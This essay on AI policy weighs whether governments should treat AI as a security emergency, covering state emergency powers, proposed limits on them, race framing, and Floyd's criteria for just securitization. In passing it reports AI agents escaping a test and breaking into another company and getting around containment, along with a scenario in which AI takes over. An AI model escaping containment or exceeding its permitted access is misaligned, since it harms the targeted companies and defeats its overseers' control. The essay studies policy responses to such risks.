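Restriction is more likely if the agent came from an American laboratory, and governors might act before Washington did. The Cato Institute notes that many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life. These laws let a governor suspend regulatory statutes, restrict movement and commandeer private property. A governor could order a large data center in the state to shut down. The company would sue, and the Justice Department, which has a unit for fighting state AI laws, might join the suit.

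Public anger would also push toward restriction. Wiblin expects that after a severe enough event, people would see interfering with AI companies as good in itself. Politicians who know little about the subject would take over from specialists and simplify the message to something like "ban superintelligence". He advises drafting good legislation now, which fits Kingdon's point about having a proposal ready. But Congress would have to pass any ban, and Trump could veto it. The White House could easily end up mobilizing AI against hackers while Congress argued about banning its most advanced forms.

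The hospitals might be running again in two weeks, but the licensing requirement for foreign users would probably stay, because no official would want to risk lifting it just before another attack.

### Limits set before a crisis

In October 2026 the Cato Institute argued that states should rewrite their emergency laws before anyone is tempted to abuse them, citing the pandemic as a warning. Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless legislators extended them, and Kentucky and Ohio added limits. These changes came after governors had used the powers and the argument had become partisan.

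The article promises four reforms and sets out three:

- *An objective trigger.* A governor would need verifiable findings, for instance from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved. Public anxiety or a laboratory's own internal warning would not be enough.
- *A quick vote.* A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days.
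- *Limits on time and scope.* Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislators would list the powers that apply to AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated laws.

Cato responds to the objection that emergencies need speed by pointing out that a governor could still act in the first hours. The vote and the time limits would allow that, but the trigger could delay action. In the hospital case, an independent body might need a week to establish that AI was involved, and most states would have to create such a body first. A trigger based on harm would work better for the opening days, since anyone can verify that six hospital systems are down. A finding that AI was involved could be required later, before the state uses powers aimed at AI companies.

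The best argument for keeping the powers broad is that legislators can't predict which ones an emergency will require. Legislators drawing up a list in 2025 would hardly have anticipated 1,200 agents organizing themselves on a message board. If such a swarm were running on rented servers inside a state, seizing or switching off those servers might be the only way to stop it. Cato wants to exclude the power to commandeer property. For such cases, legislators could let officials shut down specific machines for a few days, with a judge reviewing the order afterward.

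Federal reformers face the same choice. Healy (2024) told a Senate committee that emergency powers were like weapons in a vault, and that the collapse of the limits Congress set in 1976 had left the door open. He noted that one of these powers has been described as a potential internet "kill switch". A proposal in City Journal, published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, would leave the president's initial powers alone but end every emergency after a year unless both houses voted to extend it, with no filibuster. The president could still act quickly, but a year is a long time in AI. Trump's June restrictions on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, and by then companies had already drawn their conclusions about cooperating with the government.

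## The dispute over whether AI should be treated as a security emergency

Legal limits on emergency powers don't settle whether governments should use those powers on AI. Some people think the danger already requires it, while others think an emergency would do more harm than it prevented. Rita Floyd, whose work on functional actors came up earlier, thinks the answer depends on conditions that she has set out.

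### The case for an emergency

People who want emergency treatment disagree about its purpose. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to halt the most advanced AI, while Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the government to build it before China does. Put in its strongest form, the case they share has four premises:

1. *The danger is grave.* Frontier models can find unknown flaws in software, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into another company. A later model might help an amateur make a virus, or escape in a way that nobody could reverse.
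2. *The danger is near.* Anthropic told the White House in 2025 to expect systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields as early as late 2026 or 2027.
3. *Ordinary politics is too slow.* In September 2026 a single senator blocked a bill that would have made companies build in a way to shut down AI systems that escape control.
4. *Only the state can secure the models.* A company can't hold off a foreign intelligence service for long, and it can't make its competitors take the same precautions.

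Someone who accepts all four has good reason to act first and settle the law later, because nobody can recall a stolen model.

Floyd gave this side some support in *The Morality of Security*, a 2021 talk that shares its title with her book. She argued that scholars who always prefer ordinary politics must ignore real threats to do so, and that officials owe the public the best protection they can give, which sometimes means declaring an emergency. Her example of a leader who failed to declare one was Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president during the COVID-19 pandemic.

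The best reply to the case for emergency measures accepts that the danger is real and that the state should act, but denies that the state must break its own rules to do so. Officials could publish binding standards for guarding model weights, as they do for firms that build weapons. Government secrecy also has a mixed record, since Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. Defenders of emergency action can answer that thieves could steal the weights in an afternoon, while a standard takes months to write. That answer depends on how soon dangerous models arrive, because if they are five years away, there is time to write the standard.

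### Who decides, and in whose interest

Wæver based his objection on a passage from Thomas Hobbes, who held that whoever is responsible for keeping the peace must also judge what threatens it and what its defense requires. People who call something a security problem therefore gain the power to decide what to do about it, and Wæver thought it would be hard to stop them from using that power for their own purposes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits his worry, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth judged the company a security risk while he was a party to the dispute.

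Floyd's *Symposium introduction*, part of a published exchange with four critics, quotes Wæver's list of effects that he considered inevitable, including "the narrowing of choice" and more power for a smaller elite. She also takes the costs seriously. Her 2019 book, *The Morality of Security*, cites the criminologist Lucia Zedner, who compared security to a fire engine that may run people over in its rush to reach the fire. Floyd's own example is Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician whom London police shot dead in 2005 after mistaking him for a terrorist.

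Wæver's argument is weaker if ordinary politics is not working. Without a public decision about frontier AI, a few companies decide, and they are also a small elite. Ian Loader, a criminologist who took part in the exchange with Floyd, adds that critics of emergencies often assume the alarm is exaggerated without showing that it is. If the threat is real, delay also leads to deaths.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

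In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI as a race could itself be dangerous. They argued that governments decide how fast to move partly by guessing what their rivals will do, so talk of a race leads each government to expect the others to hurry. Each then hurries and cuts corners on safety, which gives the others evidence that they guessed right. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted people to describe AI in ways that encourage cooperation instead. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*.

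He also researched the origins of the story with others. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on that work, describes technology companies promoting the story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, used the race to argue against safety regulation, writing in an essay that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

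The fictional 2025 scenario *AI 2027* illustrates how such thinking could play out, though it is not evidence that it would. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* recounts that the scenario's American characters keep building more capable systems because they believe they will otherwise lose catastrophically to China. In one ending they slow down, with wonderful results, and in the other they race and the AI systems take over.

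One objection is that the rivalry is real. In 2017, a year before Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh published their paper, China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. If China would move just as fast whatever Americans said, changing the vocabulary would achieve little. The same objection applies to Sears's finding that national framing defeats cooperation.

But China could be competing to put cheap AI into its factories without trying to build superintelligence. An American program to win a race to superintelligence might then persuade Chinese leaders that they had to enter it. The argument is therefore strongest against claims about superintelligence, where evidence of Chinese intentions is weakest, and weaker against claims about chips or industrial AI.

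### Whether the framing makes countries less safe

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri asks whether dropping safety rules to win the AI race would deliver the security that supporters promise, leaving aside whether "race" is the right word. He calls the idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects the three assumptions he says it depends on.

- *A lead would last.* Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A country that gave up its rules would soon lose what it had gained.
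- *Rules slow companies down.* Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Environmental standards, he writes, did not kill the car industry but helped to create Tesla and BYD.
- *Speed makes a country safer overall.* He argues that deregulation would help adversaries with cyberattacks and disinformation now, put biological weapons within reach of more people later, and eventually lead states to deploy systems that they can't control.

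The first point is the most persuasive, though his figures come from a 2025 report and predate the 2026 models. It also supports the opposing case, because if capabilities spread within months, officials have more reason to guard each new model from the day it exists. The second point is the weakest, because much of the research he cites concerns pollution. A carmaker can sell a cleaner car, but a company gets no new product from testing whether its model can help make bioweapons.

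Abiri wants stronger AI regulation on security grounds, a position Wæver would have viewed with some suspicion. Security language does not always weaken rules, as Anthropic's 2025 letter to the White House showed.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) is about who decides how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry. They start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found the analysis of technological risk. Starr separated the experts' task of estimating how likely a system is to kill people from society's task of deciding how much of that risk to accept, a level called the *risk threshold*. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday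 life. He thought that letting experts also set the threshold was a sign of an autocratic society.

Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organizations have taken over the decision about how much AI risk is acceptable by citing an arms race and "existential" risks. They say these groups also use terms from safety engineering, such as "red-teaming" and "safety cases", more loosely than engineers do. Unreliable models could then enter weapons and essential infrastructure, where China could exploit their flaws, and a policy meant to strengthen the armed forces would weaken them.

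This argument applies better to military adoption than to warnings about extinction. Khlaaf and West group people who fear AI with people who want to deploy it quickly, but the two were on opposite sides of the 2026 contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The dispute still supports their main complaint, because a company and a government department were arguing over a threshold that Congress had never set. Starr's method is also hard to apply to the disasters that worry emergency advocates most, because nobody can calculate a yearly death rate for an event that has never happened.

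### The case for ordinary risk management

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells propose handling AI through the institutions that already manage other dangers. Governments would assess risks openly and by common standards, and update the rules as the technology changed. Over time AI would become an ordinary political subject that lawmakers weigh against other priorities. Their two main reasons are that an emergency pulls money and attention from other social needs, and that other countries can join a system for managing risk more easily than a campaign against an enemy. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes the related complaint that governments convene task forces on hypothetical systems while laws on workplace protections and algorithmic surveillance remain inadequate.

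Paul Roe argued in his reply to Floyd that security does not have to mean emergency. His example is a wave of burglaries by young people. The police can arrest the burglars, homeowners can put up fences and alarms, or the city can open youth centers that teach job skills. Roe calls these approaches elimination, management and transformation, and only elimination depends on force. In AI policy, a crash program to beat China is closest to elimination, regular testing of models is management, and an agreement that gave the United States and China less reason to fear each other would be transformation.

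Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge that their approach needs trust between governments, which rivals lack. They also think government control of every powerful system would probably require securitization, so ordinary management won't be enough if safety depends on that control. Their case is strongest if the danger grows slowly and governments have time to correct mistakes.

### Floyd's conditions

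Floyd thinks that securitization can be right and that scholars need a way to tell when. She borrowed the form of her answer from just war theory, which for centuries has asked when a country may fight, how it may fight and how a war should end. War and securitization are different, she says, but both involve extraordinary measures. In her theory of just securitization, the first five criteria cover starting, the next three cover conduct and the last three cover ending:

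1. *Just reason.* There is an objective existential threat. This means a danger that is likely enough to wipe out its target or destroy the target's essential character. The target can be people, another species, an ecosystem, or the order on which a state or society rests.
2. *Just referent.* The referent object deserves protection. Human beings always do. A political or social order does if it meets its members' basic needs to a minimum level and respects those of outsiders. Ecosystems and species do if they help to meet the needs of enough people.
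3. *Right intention.* The securitizing actor sincerely intends to protect the referent object that it named.
4. *Proportionality.* The expected good exceeds the expected harm, and only the good of dealing with the threat counts.
5. *Chance of success.* Securitization has a reasonable chance of success, and a better one than less harmful alternatives.
6. *Appropriate measures.* The measures fit the threat and aim only at it.
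7. *Necessity.* Officials judge the measures effective and aim for the least overall harm. The measures also do less harm to the referent object than abandoning securitization would.
8. *Discrimination.* The people who carry out the measures respect a limited number of relevant human rights.
9. *Timing.* A just securitization ends when officials have neutralized the original threat and any related new ones. An unjust one must end immediately.
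10. *Action.* Ideally officials announce the end in public, and they stop the security language and the measures at once.
11. *Long-term aim.* Officials take restorative steps suited to the case, so that the emergency doesn't return.

Meeting the first five of Floyd's criteria makes securitization permissible, but it becomes a duty only when ordinary politics has failed to deal with the threat. Floyd wants the criteria to make securitization rarer, and she accepts that perhaps no real example meets them all.

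### Testing a pause and a crash program

Suppose the president orders every American company to stop training models above a certain size for six months. Or suppose he takes over the leading laboratories, pools their computers and classifies their research to reach superintelligence before China. Either action would break normal rules to protect people from AI, but the two fare differently under Floyd's criteria.

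*Just reason* matters most, because Floyd holds that the other criteria can't be satisfied without it. The pause responds to AI systems that might escape control or help someone cause mass death. Laboratories can test for some of this, and they have seen agents get around containment. But an attack on a start-up is far from a threat to survival, and experts disagree about how quickly AI could go from one to the other. The crash program responds to the possibility that China will build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the United States. Losing self-government would be enough to meet this criterion, since it would destroy the country's essential character. Rataj, in a thesis on Floyd's theory, objects that assessments of capabilities and intentions are highly uncertain. Her objection is more serious for the crash program, because the threat it responds to depends on China's abilities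 and intentions as well as on the technology.

The pause easily satisfies *just referent* if its purpose is to protect human beings. A program to protect the American political order satisfies it only if that order meets its own people's basic needs and respects the needs of outsiders. In the exchange with Floyd, the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale argued that white supremacy threatens the basic needs of African Americans. A program that aimed only to prevent domination by China might respect outsiders' needs, but one that aimed to dominate everyone else would not.

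Judging *right intention* requires evidence about the particular president. A pause that spared a favored company would fail this test, as would a crash program meant mainly to bring critical laboratories under political control. Companies' enthusiasm for the race does not settle the matter, because Floyd's criterion concerns the sincerity of whoever declares the emergency.

Under *proportionality*, a measure's benefits count only if they address the threats the president named. Unless those threats included disease or job loss, new medicines from a state-run laboratory don't count in favor of the crash program, and jobs saved from automation don't count in favor of the pause. The harms do count. The pause would delay useful products and cost investors money, and it could reduce the American lead if China kept going. The crash program could speed up a rival's work, leave less time for safety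 and tempt a nuclear power to attack first. In both cases, whether the good outweighs the harm depends on how China would respond, which nobody knows.

Wolfendale took the *chance of success* criterion to rule out resistance that was likely to fail, but Floyd replied that it requires only that securitization have better prospects than milder alternatives. The pause must therefore be compared with compulsory testing and outside evaluators. It looks better if companies are already training the dangerous models, and worse if they can resume where they stopped. The crash program must be compared with private development under tighter security. Its supporters have to show that the government would both move faster and lose fewer secrets, and the spying on the Manhattan Project is evidence against the second claim.

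Whether an order meets the conduct criteria depends on its details. Floyd (2019), in *Just Conduct in Securitization*, rules out measures that exceed the threat or target another issue. A pause that also covered small models used in hospitals would fail the *appropriate measures* criterion, as would a crash program that was also used to exempt companies from copyright law.

*Necessity* is a particular problem for the crash program. If haste made Americans more likely to lose control of the technology, the program could do more harm to the people it was meant to protect than abandoning the program would.

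On *discrimination*, a fair pause would let companies contest a closure. A crash program would have to screen its engineers. Excluding people because of their citizenship, as the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter did, punishes most of them for something they would never do.

Under the criteria for ending an emergency, officials must state what evidence would show that the threat is over, and neither plan yet includes this. For the pause, the evidence could be that models pass a set of containment tests, though experts have not agreed on which tests to use. For the crash program, the threat would last as long as China could restart its own work, which might be forever. Officials would also have to tell the public that the emergency was over and repair the damage, for example by returning laboratories to their owners and releasing research that no longer needed protection.

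If people agreed on the facts, the criteria would often be enough to settle the matter. Someone who believes that uncontrollable systems are a year away, that tests can't catch them and that China would also stop will find the pause permissible. Someone who believes that China is close to superintelligence and would never agree to stop may find the crash program permissible, if the government can run it safely. Floyd asks for a judgment on the available evidence, but two honest officials could judge the same evidence differently.

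### What the criteria leave out

Floyd does not require public agreement for securitization to be just. She also leaves out the just war requirement of a legitimate authority, because groups other than states can securitize. Loader found the absence of public legitimacy surprising. *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* defends overriding people's objections in some cases. During the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in 2014 and 2015, many people in the affected areas opposed emergency measures, and at first many denied that there was a disease. Doctors could point to the sick and the dead, whereas a president who ordered a pause on AI would have only forecasts and test results to show. Public consent therefore matters more as a check in the case of AI.

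Loader also doubts that officials in a crisis would stop to work through a list. Floyd answers that there is often more time than people think. In Britain, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson first telling people with symptoms of COVID-19 to stay at home and the lockdown becoming law. With AI, officials could do much of this work before a crisis, since they already know which measures people are proposing.

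Roe also argues that a legislature can approve harmful policies after careful debate. Congress could fund a crash program through hearings and an ordinary vote, breaking no rule, and still start a race. Floyd replies that such a policy isn't securitization because it comes without a claim of threat. But Congress would almost certainly have heard claims of a threat from China, so her questions about harm and alternatives would still be worth asking.

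### Where the sides really differ

The three positions overlap more than their slogans suggest. Abiri accepts that AI poses national security challenges, and those who favor treating AI as an emergency don't usually want permanent emergency rule. Much of the dispute is about three predictions.

The first disagreement is about how near the danger is. Emergency advocates think dangerous systems will arrive before Congress can act. Khlaaf and West call existential risks speculative, while Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells take the risks seriously but think institutions can adapt in time. For Floyd, securitization is more likely to work better than ordinary politics when the danger is near, so changing the estimate by a year could change her answer about a six-month pause.

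People also disagree about whether rivals would match American restraint. Abiri writes that the only way to win "is not to play", but if one country stopped, others might continue. If China would stop too, the pause becomes much more attractive and the crash program loses most of its justification, because a less harmful option would be available. Both sides can cite biological weapons. The United States gave them up first and a treaty followed, but the Soviet Union signed it and cheated. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh would add that the prediction can affect the outcome, because a government that expects cheating and starts a crash program makes the other side less likely to hold back.

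Finally, emergency advocates assume that a government can give its powers back, and Floyd requires it to. Fiona de Londras, a law professor who took part in the exchange with Floyd, is skeptical. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the UN Security Council required every member state to change its criminal law to fight the financing of terrorism. De Londras writes that the UN has always renewed the time-limited mandates of the committees and offices that followed, and that many of the legal changes never had an end date. She sees no way to undo this system, while Floyd thinks that ending one like it would be politically difficult but not impossible.

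This difference matters more for the crash program than for the pause. A six-month ban could expire automatically if the order were written that way. To end a crash program, a president would have to tell thousands of scientists and officials to stop while a rival might still be working.
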